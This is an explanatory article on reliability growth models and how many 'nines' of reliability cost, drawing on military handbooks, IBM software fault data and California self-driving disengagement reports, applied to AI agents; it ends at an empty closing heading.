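# Reliability growth of AI agents and the cost of eliminating rare failures

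## What reliability is and how engineers model its growth

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. The US Department of Defense defines it in similar words in *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), its handbook on how weapons become dependable during development. Engineers developed the subject through work on aircraft parts, vehicles and missiles. They now apply it to driverless cars and to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by operating other software.

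An AI agent may complete nine tasks in ten early in its development and still need years of work before it can run unsupervised. Part of the reason is that a failure can cost far more than a success saves. Suppose each completed task saves the user $10 and each failed one costs $1,000. At a 90% success rate, a hundred tasks save $900 and lose $10,000. The user breaks even only when about one task in a hundred fails. This break-even point is the deployable error rate, the failure rate below which unsupervised use is worth more than its mistakes cost. It is far lower where a mistake can kill someone. Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate how much use and repair it takes to bring an agent's early failure rate down to the deployable one.

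### Failures, exposure and nines

Engineers must define failure before they can count failures. For a self-driving car, a failure might be a crash or any moment when the person behind the wheel had to take over, and the two definitions give very different counts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent can fail even when its answer is right, for instance if it breached someone's privacy while producing it. By their definition, an agent succeeds if it notices it is stuck and hands the job to a person. They also want every reliability claim to come with documented evidence and a description of the operating domain: the places, conditions and tasks for which the makers intend the system. The domain matters because a car's record on dry streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how it would drive in Boston snow.

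Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in units such as miles, hours of work, tasks, or tool calls (an agent's single requests to another program). Dividing failures by exposure gives the failure rate, and the inverse is the mean distance or mean time between failures. A fleet that fails 50 times in 100,000 miles averages 2,000 miles between failures. A rival fleet that fails 500 times in 10 million miles has more failures but one-tenth the failure rate.

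Engineers often describe reliability in "nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the probability of failure, so going from 90% to 99% success adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another.

A reliability percentage is meaningful only if the unit it applies to is stated. For example, suppose a car is "99% reliable" and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. If the figure applies to each mile, the car fails about every 100 miles on average, or 120 times a year. If it applies to each ten-mile trip, the car fails about every 1,000 miles. If it applies to each year of driving, the car fails about every 1.2 million miles, which is 12,000 times the distance in the per-mile case.

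People usually confuse an agent's reliability on a single step with its reliability on a whole task. If a task takes n steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the standard example of a hundred-step task, which succeeds only 36.6% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and only 0.6% of the time if each step is 95% reliable. To finish that task 99% of the time, an agent needs about 99.99% reliability on each step, two more nines than 99%.

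Liang uses the same formula to calculate how often a person must check the agent's work. To keep at least an 80% chance that every step between checks succeeds, the person must check every 2 steps when the agent is 90% reliable per step, every 22 steps at 99%, and every 223 steps at 99.9%. Each additional nine of per-step reliability therefore lets the agent work unsupervised for about ten times as many steps.

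The 36.6% figure for a hundred steps at 99% each assumes that the steps fail independently, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying probabilities where nobody has shown this. Without that assumption, the task's success rate could in principle lie anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if all the failed steps fall in the same 1% of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one. An agent that corrects its own mistakes also does better than p^n, since a wrong step need not make the task fail.

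### The cycle of use, failure and repair

American weapons programmes use a routine called "test, analyze, and fix", which the National Research Council describes in *Reliability Growth Models* (2015). Engineers run the system until it fails, trace the failure to its cause, change the design, and run the system again. The second run shows whether the change removed the fault and whether it introduced a new one. Reliability rises in steps, and the early steps tend to be the largest because the most frequent faults turn up first.

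The Department of Defense distinguishes a repair from a fix. A repair, such as replacing a burnt-out part with an identical one, gets the machine running again but doesn't change its failure rate. Reliability grows only with a fix, which changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people run and maintain the machine. The vocabulary is looser for AI systems. Pan and colleagues use "repair" to mean a lasting change, such as retraining a model, revising a policy or tightening a permission check.

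Fixes seldom work completely. In past military programmes, a fix removed on average 70% of the failure rate of the fault it addressed, with programme averages from 55% to 85%, though the Department of Defense notes that software fixes may do better. Managers also leave some faults unfixed, for example in components they bought off the shelf. Together these limit how far reliability can grow. Suppose engineers target the faults that cause 95% of the initial failures, which the handbook treats as close to the most a programme should plan on, and each fix removes 70% of its fault's failure rate. After they have fixed all of those faults, about a third of the original failure rate remains, so the mean time between failures has roughly tripled, a gain of about half a nine. Further growth would require better fixes or a new design.

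*Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), tells programmes to continue the cycle after a system is fielded, if necessary, until it meets its requirements. Driverless cars and software agents get most of their exposure from use in the field.

### Duane's line and Crow's statistics

J. T. Duane reported in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964) that several quite different machines had improved at "remarkably similar rates" during development. According to SARS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British manual for defence engineers, Duane worked at General Electric and his data covered five types of system, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. He plotted the average failure rate since the start of testing against the total hours of testing, both on logarithmic axes, and the points fell close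 to a straight line.

A straight line on such a plot is a power law. Write T for the total exposure so far and N(T) for the number of failures so far. Then

N(T) = K T^(1−a)

where K sets the scale and a is the growth exponent. With a = 0 the failures keep arriving at a constant pace and nothing improves. The larger a is, the faster they thin out. Dividing by T gives the average failure rate since the start, K T^(−a). A person about to use the machine cares more about its failure rate now, which is the slope of N(T):

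current failure rate = (1−a) K T^(−a)

The current failure rate is only 1−a times the average, because the average includes failures from early versions that have since been replaced.

Duane drew a line through points but had no way to express how far chance might have moved them. In the 1970s, Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, supplied the statistics. In his model, failures occur at random, and the formula for N(T) gives their expected number. The chance of a failure in the next hour falls as T^(−a), and the counts in separate stretches of time are independent. This is called a non-homogeneous Poisson process. An analyst can use the model to estimate a from the failure times, put a margin of error around the estimate, and test whether the power law fits the data.

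The cost of a nine follows in two lines. Suppose the current failure rate has some value at exposure T1, and engineers want a tenth of it at T2. Since the rate goes as T^(−a), they need (T2/T1)^(−a) = 1/10, and so

T2/T1 = 10^(1/a)

The exponent determines how quickly reliability grows during testing. Duane thought 0.5 would fit all systems, but the Department of Defense now calls that unrealistic. In its historical data, systems whose use is measured in time or distance have an average exponent of 0.34, with a range of 0.23 to 0.53, while missiles have a median of 0.47. *Duane plots*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for virtually all reliability improvement tests.

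| Growth exponent a | Total exposure must grow by a factor of | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | The mathematical limit |
| 0.6 | 46 | Near the best practice NIST knows of |
| 0.5 | 100 | Duane's supposed universal value |
| 0.4 | about 320 | The planning value SARS recommends |
| 0.34 | about 870 | Military average, time or distance |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 | A minimally effective test, by NIST's rule of thumb |
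| 0.1 | 10 billion | Development with little thought for reliability, per SARS |

The exponent cannot exceed 1, because the count of past failures, N, never goes down. If engineers remove every fault early and no more failures occur, N stays fixed and the average failure rate falls as 1/T. Adding a nine to that average therefore requires increasing T by at least a factor of 10, as shown in the top row.

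In a small test from NIST, a machine ran for 1,500 hours and failed eight times, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The gaps between failures mostly lengthen, and fitting the formula to these times gives an exponent of 0.437. The average time between failures is 1,500/8, or 187.5 hours, over the whole test, but by the end it has risen to 187.5/(1−0.437), or about 333 hours.

Adding one more nine, which means reaching 3,330 hours between failures, requires the exposure to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.437), or 194, to about 291,000 hours. One machine running continuously would take 33 years. A hundred machines would take four months, provided the engineers could diagnose and fix faults at that pace and keep every machine up to date. A second nine would multiply the total by 194 again, to about 57 million hours, which would take the same hundred machines about 65 years.

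The number of repairs grows more slowly than the number of test hours, because each failure takes longer to arrive than the one before. By 291,000 hours the formula gives about 155 failures in total, 19 times the original eight. Each additional nine multiplies the total number of failures by 10^(1/a − 1), which is 10 for a = 0.5 and about 215 for a = 0.3. Costs therefore rise more slowly for a team that pays mostly for engineers' time than for one that pays mostly for test hours.

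An exponent estimated from eight failures is very uncertain, though. The next nine in this example would have needed around 70,000 hours if the exponent had been 0.6, and about 3.2 million if it had been 0.3. Even a tiny error matters when budgeting for tests. In an example from SARS, raising the exponent from 0.40 to 0.41 cuts the planned test from 9,000 hours to 7,600.

Liang repeats the view of Andrej Karpathy, once Tesla's head of AI, that every nine takes roughly equal engineering effort (his "march of nines"). Under the power law, each nine can also take the same amount of time, as long as use keeps growing exponentially. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year and a is 0.5, each nine requires a hundredfold increase in mileage, which takes 6.6 years each time. With a test fleet of fixed size, each nine takes far longer than the last.

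### What the models assume

The formula's only input is exposure, so it works only while everything else stays the same, including the operating domain and the definition of failure. The National Research Council imagines a system that engineers first test in the cold, where they find and fix several faults, and then test in the heat. The failure rate may rise even though the system has fewer faults. Similarly, if a company changes its definition of failure to exclude takeovers that its staff judge harmless, its curve improves without any repair.

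Caleb King, who develops reliability software at the statistics firm JMP, ran into this when he fitted growth models to data on Waymo's self-driving test cars. The data were monthly counts of driver takeovers, taken from Waymo's annual reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. No single curve fit them well, and he saw about four phases. The typical gap between takeovers across the fleet shrank from roughly a week in the best stretch to roughly a day in 2021. He counted takeovers per month rather than per mile, so his figures depend on how much and where the fleet drove as well as on how reliable the cars were.

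The repairs must also work, and engineers must make them promptly and with steady effort. SARS treats a major redesign as partly a new machine, which needs a new starting point on the plot. This makes growth hard to track for AI systems, whose makers replace the whole model every few months. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer apply whenever the model, a prompt or a tool changes. They also found no long-run field log for agents that records both failures and exposure, so nobody can yet estimate *a* for agents the way NIST does for its machine.

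Some engineers doubt the power law. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center examined 14 sets of failure times, most of them from military handbooks. He saw a short early drop followed by a constant failure rate in nine sets, and no growth at all in four. If he is right, testing past the early drop improves reliability very little. However, he estimates the starting rate from the first failure alone. Even a machine that never improves has about a 63% chance of first failing sooner than its average time between failures, which can look like an early drop. All four sets without growth come from a handbook on test methods, and Jones concedes that a test cannot show growth if nobody fixes anything.

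The National Research Council's panel accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions are checked, for tracking progress. It did not support using them for long-range prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would show that they fail "past the very near future". The military record gives little reason to disagree. In Department of Defense data, the mean time between failures at the start of development averaged 30% of its mature value, and the lowest ratio was 15%. A typical programme therefore improved about threefold and the best less than sevenfold, short of the tenfold improvement needed for one more nine. Using a growth exponent from those programmes to forecast three more nines means extrapolating well beyond the range in which engineers measured it.

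## Software faults at IBM: why the rarest failures cost most to remove

Duane's line describes how quickly the failure rate falls but doesn't explain why each nine takes so much exposure. Edward Adams of IBM supplied much of the explanation in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), although he was trying to work out which software fixes a customer should install. Here, a fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is an occasion when that mistake causes a user trouble. One fault can cause many failures.

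*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams spent several years tracing the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products, and reprints his figures. He sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a customer would run the product before a given fault caused a failure. For the rarest class, that average was 5,000 years. IBM could see such faults because many customers ran the same product at once, and 5,000 copies running for a year add up to 5,000 years of use.

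| Average running time before one such fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults but account for 53.7% of the failures, while the two rarest contain 61.6% of the faults and account for 2.9% of the failures. The nine products differed very little, with the rarest class containing between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in each. Hatton summarises the same study as finding that about 2% of the faults cause most of the failures.

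Removing one fault that causes a failure every 1.58 years on average lowers the failure rate as much as removing about 3,200 faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. But making a product very reliable also requires removing the rare faults. If a product has 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, 334 belong to the rarest class, and together those alone would cause a failure about every 15 years on each copy.

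Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life. Once the code had seen hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer should leave most newly found faults alone until they caused trouble. If a customer runs one copy for ten years, a fault that causes a failure once every 1.58 years on average has a 99.8% chance of appearing, while one that does so every 5,000 years has a 0.2% chance. Installing a fix takes work and can introduce a new fault. If the fix for the rarer fault has more than a 0.2% chance of causing similar trouble, the customer is better off without it.

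Cobb and Mills used the table to argue for testing software by imitating real use, which finds the frequent faults first. Testers who instead try to exercise every path through a program find rare and frequent faults roughly in proportion to how many of each exist, so most of the faults they fix rarely cause failures. Cobb and Mills calculate that a fix found by imitating use is worth 21 times as much, but this figure depends on the unit of time they chose (thousands of months). Comparing how much an average fix reduces the failure rate under each method gives a factor of about 30. This advantage applies to the first fixes and shrinks as testers remove the frequent faults.

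### From fault rates to a growth exponent

Suppose a fault causes failures at random at a rate r, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still present after exposure T is e^(−rT). While present, it adds r to the program's failure rate, so on average it contributes

r e^(−rT)

and the program's remaining failure rate is the sum of these contributions over all its faults. Faults with r far above 1/T have nearly all gone by then. Faults with r far below 1/T are nearly all still there, but each contributes little. Most of what remains comes from faults with r somewhere near 1/T.

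How fast the total falls depends on how many faults there are at each rate. Suppose they lie evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between one failure per 10 years and one per 100 years as between one per 100 and one per 1,000. The number of faults with rates between r and r + dr is then k dr/r, where k is a constant. The remaining failure rate is

∫ r e^(−rT) (k/r) dr = k ∫ e^(−rT) dr = k/T

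with the integrals running from zero to infinity. The growth exponent a is therefore 1, and tenfold exposure buys one nine. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive this result and note that each tenfold range of rates then holds 2.3k faults. Every nine thus takes about the same number of repairs, even though it takes ten times as much use to find the faults that need repairing.

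Some experimental evidence supports this. *Software reliability* reports an experiment in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and estimated the failure rate of each error. The rates varied widely, which ruled out many popular models of the time. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected, so each correction cut the rate by roughly the same proportion.

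Now suppose rare faults outnumber frequent ones. Let the number of faults between r and r + dr be c r^(−1−s) dr, with c a constant and s between 0 and 1. Each tenfold drop in r then brings 10^s times as many faults. The remaining failure rate is

c ∫ r^(−s) e^(−rT) dr

Write u = rT, so that r = u/T and dr = du/T. The powers of T come out of the integral, leaving

c T^(−(1−s)) ∫ u^(−s) e^(−u) du

The integral is now a constant, so the failure rate falls as T^(−(1−s)) and the growth exponent is 1−s. With s = 0.5, each tenfold range of rates holds 3.2 times as many faults as the range above it, and each additional nine requires a hundredfold increase in exposure. The average exponent of 0.34 in the military data would follow from s = 0.66, which puts 4.6 times as many faults in each tenfold range as in the one above it. Weak fixes would also slow the growth, so this is only one possible explanation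 of those data.

Adams's faults don't follow either formula exactly. Neighbouring classes in his table differ in failure rate by a factor of about 3.2. Among the most frequent faults, each rarer class contains about 2.5 times as many faults as the one before, which corresponds to s = 0.8. Among the rarest, it contains only 1.2 times as many, which corresponds to s = 0.15. The growth exponent should therefore rise as testing continues.

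Putting his eight classes into the sum of r e^(−rT) confirms this. The failure rate falls to 38% of its starting value after 10 years of total use, 12% after 100 years and 2.4% after 1,000 years. The growth exponent is about 0.5 between 10 and 100 years and 0.7 between 100 and 1,000. The first nine takes about 140 years of use, and reaching the second takes about 2,400 years in total. That is 17 times as much, far less than the hundredfold increase that an exponent of 0.5 implies. With 5,000 customers, IBM would have accumulated enough use for the first nine in about ten days and for both in about six months.

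These figures are optimistic because they assume that every failure leads at once to a perfect fix on every copy. Cobb and Mills describe the table as covering only faults that some user had run into. If so, it omits the faults nobody had met yet, most of which would be rare.

### A worst-case bound

Engineers seldom know the rates of the faults they haven't found. Bishop and Bloomfield, who worked at the London firm Adelard, showed that they can still put a ceiling on the failure rate if they can estimate the number of faults. A single fault's contribution, r e^(−rT), is small when r is tiny, because the fault hardly ever strikes. It is also small when r is large, because engineers will probably have removed the fault already. The slope of the contribution with respect to r is e^(−rT)(1 − rT), which is zero at r = 1/T. The contribution is greatest there, at 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718.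 A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(eT)

For example, if a program starts with 100 faults and runs for 10,000 hours, its failure rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0037 per hour, which means a mean time between failures of at least 272 hours. After 100,000 hours, the minimum rises to 2,720 hours.

The bound falls as 1/T, which is compatible with growth exponents below 1 because a program with finitely many faults can't keep producing ever larger numbers of rarer ones. Once the program has been used for much longer than its rarest faults usually take to appear, its failure rate drops quickly. If N is huge, though, practical use may never reach that point. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, where finding and fixing them doesn't improve the program at all.

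The program's failure rate equals the bound only if all its faults have the same rate r and T equals 1/r. If the fault rates are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across five powers of ten, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. For Adams's mixture, it is a little over half the bound after 1,000 years of use.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound, a minimum time between failures, with records of real systems. For a telephone switch called Tropico-R, they assumed that the total number of faults was 1.5 times the number already known. The switch sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the predicted minimum. Its reliability worsened again late in the record, apparently because new sites configured or used the switch differently and exposed new faults. In two other data sets, the time between failures varied widely, and for a system called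 SYS1 it sometimes fell below the minimum. The bound assumes that a system is used in a stable way, which probably wasn't true of these systems.

Since the bound is proportional to N, starting with half as many faults helps as much as doubling the exposure. Cobb and Mills favoured starting with fewer faults and promoted a method called Cleanroom, in which developers prove on paper that each piece of code meets its specification before anyone runs it. Their most striking example is IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, whose developers used some of these ideas. It contained 63,000 lines of code, and nobody had reported a software failure in more than six years of use by millions of people. The method's advocates chose this example, and a typewriter performs a narrow task, but it shows that a team can sometimes achieve high reliability by introducing fewer faults.

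### Fixes that add faults

A programmer who changes one part of a program may break another part that relied on the old behaviour, which engineers call a regression. So far we have assumed that each repair removes one fault and has no other effect.

Suppose each fix has a probability q of introducing one new fault. Fixing the original N faults then introduces qN new ones on average, fixing those introduces q²N more, and so on, so engineers have to fix an average of N/(1−q) faults in total. That is 25% more than N if one fix in five introduces a fault and twice N if half do, and the total grows without limit as q approaches 1.

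The value of q in practice is hard to establish. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced were caused by attempts to fix earlier ones. Taken literally, this would put q above one half. In his summary of the paper, Adams says only that fixes can cause additional problems, and Cobb and Mills were promoting a method that avoided this kind of debugging.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that occasional bad fixes do little harm in the long run. A new fault introduced at time t can add at most 1/(e(T − t)) to the expected failure rate at time T, which is close to 1/(eT) once T is much larger than t. In one of their experiments, a bad fix caused a failure far sooner than expected from the bound but had little effect on later reliability growth. Poor diagnosis does more harm, because the bound rises by a factor of d if engineers need to see d failures before they can find and fix the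 fault.

### Why retraining is a different kind of repair

Bishop and Bloomfield's argument depends on each fix leaving the other faults unchanged. This is often roughly true of ordinary software, where a programmer can change a few lines without touching the rest. But a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and it uses many of the same weights for very different inputs. When engineers retrain it on the cases it got wrong, they adjust these shared weights, which can change its behaviour on cases it used to get right. There is also no obvious way to count a network's faults, so it is unclear what N would be.

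Retraining can also do better than an ordinary fix, because one round of training could remove many rare faults at once. For example, a network that learns to handle one oddly shaped lorry may learn to handle others it has never seen. We can't tell from the theory of separate faults whether this gain outweighs the regressions.

In the worst case, each retraining creates a fresh set of faults. If a company replaces its network every month, runs each version for 10,000 hours, and starts each one with 100 faults, the bound guarantees 272 hours between failures at the end of the first month and the same 272 hours at the end of the fiftieth, because none of the earlier exposure counts. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between this and ordinary software, since a retrained network usually keeps much of its old behaviour. Engineers can catch the return of known faults by rerunning every case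 that has failed before, but a new rare fault takes about as much exposure to find as an old one did.

Pan and colleagues suggest research on growth models that account for the model version and its training data, but data for such models are scarce. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, reviewed the available data sets and built a public repository for them. They attribute the shortage partly to companies, which often treat their failure records as proprietary. The closest example they describe to a growth curve for a retrained network is from Min and colleagues, who in 2022 fitted several growth models to two years of driver takeovers in California's self-driving test cars. The companies presumably retrained their networks and changed other software during that time. A falling curve can show that a company's cars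 improved per mile, but it can't separate the faults that retraining removed from the ones it added.

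## California's disengagement reports, 2015 to 2025

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars on the state's roads to file public annual reports of how far the cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged". A disengagement happens when the system or its safety driver ends autonomous driving because of a failure or a safety concern, whether or not the car crashes. The safety driver sits in the test car, watches the system and can take over.

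The reports give both failures and miles driven, so they allow a direct test of whether each cut in the failure rate takes more use than the last. Up to 2020, the miles needed for each cut rose more slowly than most of the military data would suggest, and at Waymo they may not have risen at all. After 2020, the reports are nearly useless for this test because the most mature cars began to drop out of them.

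### What companies had to report

A reporting year runs from December to November. Companies list each test vehicle, its autonomous miles for each month, and the date, place and cause of each disengagement. Until December 2017 they gave only monthly totals of disengagements, so detailed statistical analysis starts with that month.

According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports omit simulation, private roads, driving in other states, and any system below Level 3 on the car industry's automation scale. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the car does all the driving while the system is on, so the reports don't cover Tesla's supervised system, which a driver must watch constantly. The reports also omit everything a company does under a deployment permit, which allows it to offer the cars to the public. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test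 Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* records that at the start of 2025, 31 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could operate commercially.

These omissions affect any estimate of how much exposure it takes to add a nine of reliability. If Waymo finds a fault in simulation or in Arizona and fixes it, its California figures improve, but the California mileage excludes the exposure that revealed the fault. The improvement therefore seems to have required less exposure than it did.

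### Waymo and Cruise, year by year

Waymo and Cruise drove the most test miles in the late 2010s. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, and General Motors bought Cruise in 2016.

| Year to November | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | – | – | 5,128 |
| 2017 | Waymo | 352,500 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 and 2019 | Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 12,099 |
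| 2020 | Waymo | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2016 | Cruise | about 10,000 | about 185 | 54 |
| 2018 | Cruise | 447,600 | 86 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 831,000 | 68 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | Cruise | – | – | 28,520 |

Waymo's figures for 2016 and 2017 come from The Robot Report, and Cruise's for 2016 come from Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives both companies' combined totals for 2018 and 2019. Cruise's 2018 row is its two-year total minus the 2019 figures in the news article *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. Waymo drove about 13,200 miles per disengagement in 2019, which puts its 2018 figure at about 11,000. The 2020 figures for miles per disengagement come from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in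 Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), and Waymo's total mileage that year comes from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*.

Short stretches of this record are easy to misread. In November 2017, Waymo's cars drove 30,517 miles with one disengagement, a rate about as good as the company's average for 2020. At the 2017 average rate, we would expect between five and six disengagements over that distance, and the chance of one or none is about 3%. But if the cars drove a similar distance each month, the chance of at least one month this good in a year is over a quarter.

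The growth exponent between two years is the logarithm of the fall in the failure rate divided by the logarithm of the rise in total exposure. Each year's rate belongs roughly to the middle of that year's miles. From 2017 to 2020, Waymo's failure rate fell by a factor of 5.35. If the exposure starts from zero in December 2016, it rose from 176,000 miles in the middle of 2017's driving to 3.38 million in the middle of 2020's, a factor of 19.2. The exponent is then

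a = ln 5.35 / ln 19.2 = 0.57

But Waymo's cars weren't new in December 2016. SFBay's *Self-driving cars improving after 1 million miles* covered the reports for 2016, and starting the count at the round million in its headline changes the factor from 19.2 to 3.7 and the exponent to 1.28. With an exponent of 0.57, one more nine requires total exposure to grow 58-fold. With 1.28, it requires sixfold growth. (The limit of 1 applies to a machine's whole history, so the exponent between two particular years can exceed it.)

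A simpler calculation doesn't depend on where the count starts. Waymo's distance between disengagements rose from 5,596 to 12,099 miles over about 1.53 million miles of California testing, then to 29,945 over the next 1.67 million. That is 1.38 million miles per doubling for the earlier gain and 1.28 million for the later one. With an exponent of 1, the best case for a power law, the later gain should have taken more than twice as many miles per doubling as the earlier one. On these figures, Waymo's further reductions in its disengagement rate did not take more miles per doubling.

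The evidence for this is thin, because the 2020 average rests on only 21 disengagements. With so few, the true average distance between disengagements could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. If it was 20,000, the later gain would have taken 2.4 million miles per doubling, well above the earlier figure. The year was also unusual because it was the first of the pandemic. Waymo drove less than half its average mileage for the previous two years, probably in different traffic.

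Cruise started from a much worse position and improved far more, by about 2.7 nines in four years. Midway through its 2016 driving, it had covered about 5,000 miles under the programme. Midway through 2020, the total was between 1.7 and 2.1 million, assuming that it drove about as far in 2020 as in 2019 and no further in 2017 than in 2018. Those figures give an exponent just above 1, so total mileage had to grow about ninefold for each nine. This supports the common reading in its mildest form, since each nine took Cruise many more miles than the last, but not the hundreds of times more that the average military exponent implies. The 2016 figure of 54 miles per disengagement may also exaggerate the gain, because a company new to the rule could have reported takeovers that it would later have called routine.

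Waymo's disengagement rate rose in 2021. The company drove more than 2.3 million test miles, or about 6,300 a day, and King found roughly one takeover a day across the fleet. This implies 6,000 to 8,000 miles per disengagement, about a quarter of the 2020 distance, so the exponent from 2020 to 2021 is negative. The drop is more likely to reflect Waymo's expanding tests in San Francisco, which is harder to drive in than the suburbs, than a decline in the cars' abilities.

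A growth exponent for the years after 2021 would mean little, because calculating it requires total exposure and total failures, and these reports exclude the companies' commercial operation from both. If the most experienced cars leave the record, the failure rate then describes the newest vehicles and the hardest routes, while the cumulative mileage still includes the miles the experienced cars drove before they left.

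### Two studies of the same 479 disengagements

Yearly averages can't show whether a trend is larger than chance would produce. Two groups of statisticians tested this using the disengagements that Waymo, Cruise and two smaller companies, Pony AI and Zoox, reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Vehicles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | Scatter relative to pure chance |
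|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 12,099 | −2% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 8,303 | −7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 4,439 | −14% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 1,686 | +1% | 1.12 |

The vehicle counts come from Hong and colleagues, whose group included King, and the last two columns from Pan and colleagues.

Hong and colleagues tracked individual vehicles. In their model, a car's expected disengagements on a given day equal the miles it drove that day times a baseline rate, which changes over time and is the same for all of a company's cars. They modeled this baseline with three standard curves from software reliability and with a spline, a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. In the best standard curves, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles over the two years, Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05, and Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.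 They concluded that the cars' reliability was improving overall.

They also tested whether some cars in the same fleet were more prone to disengagements than others, and found almost no sign of it. This is to be expected if most failures come from software that every car shares.

Pony AI's result shows that a steep curve can be based on little data. Its fitted rate falls from 10 disengagements per thousand miles to near 0.1, a gain of two nines in two years. But for the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. The starting point is therefore estimated from a handful of disengagements in a few thousand miles, and the curve's margin of error is very wide.

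Pan and colleagues published a coarser analysis of the same files in September 2026. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of disengagements per mile. A negative β means the cars are improving. The estimates of β are −0.072 for Cruise and −0.146 for Pony AI, which are falls in disengagements per mile of about 7% and 14% a month. Both are too large to put down to chance. At those rates, adding a nine, meaning a tenfold drop in disengagements per mile, would take Cruise 32 months and Pony AI 16. Cruise's yearly averages are consistent with its estimate. Its distance between disengagements grew 2.3-fold from 2018 to 2019 and again from 2019 to 2020, which is about 7% a month.

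For Waymo, the estimate is −0.021, a 2% monthly fall in the failure rate. The standard error is 0.016, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Over two years, that would mean anything from a 70% fall to a rise of more than 25%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course would have been to keep monitoring Waymo's cars and not to report progress.

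The companies compare differently by number of disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Waymo has the most disengagements of the four because it drove the furthest, but it has the lowest rate per mile. Zoox has about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo and a rate seven times as high. Raw counts can also mislead about trends within one company. Cruise's disengagements fell by only a fifth from 2018 to 2019, but its cars drove nearly twice as far, so its rate per mile fell by more than half.

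Clustering matters because it makes a trend look more certain than it is. The simplest statistical model treats disengagements as independent, in which case the monthly counts scatter around their expected values by a predictable amount. Pan and colleagues measured the real scatter as

φ = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected, divided by the degrees of freedom

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of quantities the model estimates. Pure chance gives a φ near 1. Waymo's was 2.03, so its disengagements came in bunches, as they might if one faulty software version or one set of roadworks set off several in the same month. If five takeovers share a cause, they say little more about the cars than one takeover does. Waymo's 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and Pony AI's 43 about as much as 14.

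To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error by the square root of φ. Waymo's rises from 0.011 to 0.016, so its improvement, which looks borderline without the correction, could easily be chance. The correction doesn't show what caused the bunching, which could also come from changes in routes or in the mix of cars.

In the earlier study, the flexible spline fitted the data for Waymo and Pony AI far better than any of the standard curves, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but it made little difference for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two companies with high values of φ, so both methods seem to have detected bursts of disengagements that a smooth growth curve can't fit. The two Waymo estimates are consistent, since a rate that halves in two years falls by about 3% a month, which is well within the later study's margin of error. They differ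 mainly in how certain the fall is.

### What the count leaves to judgement

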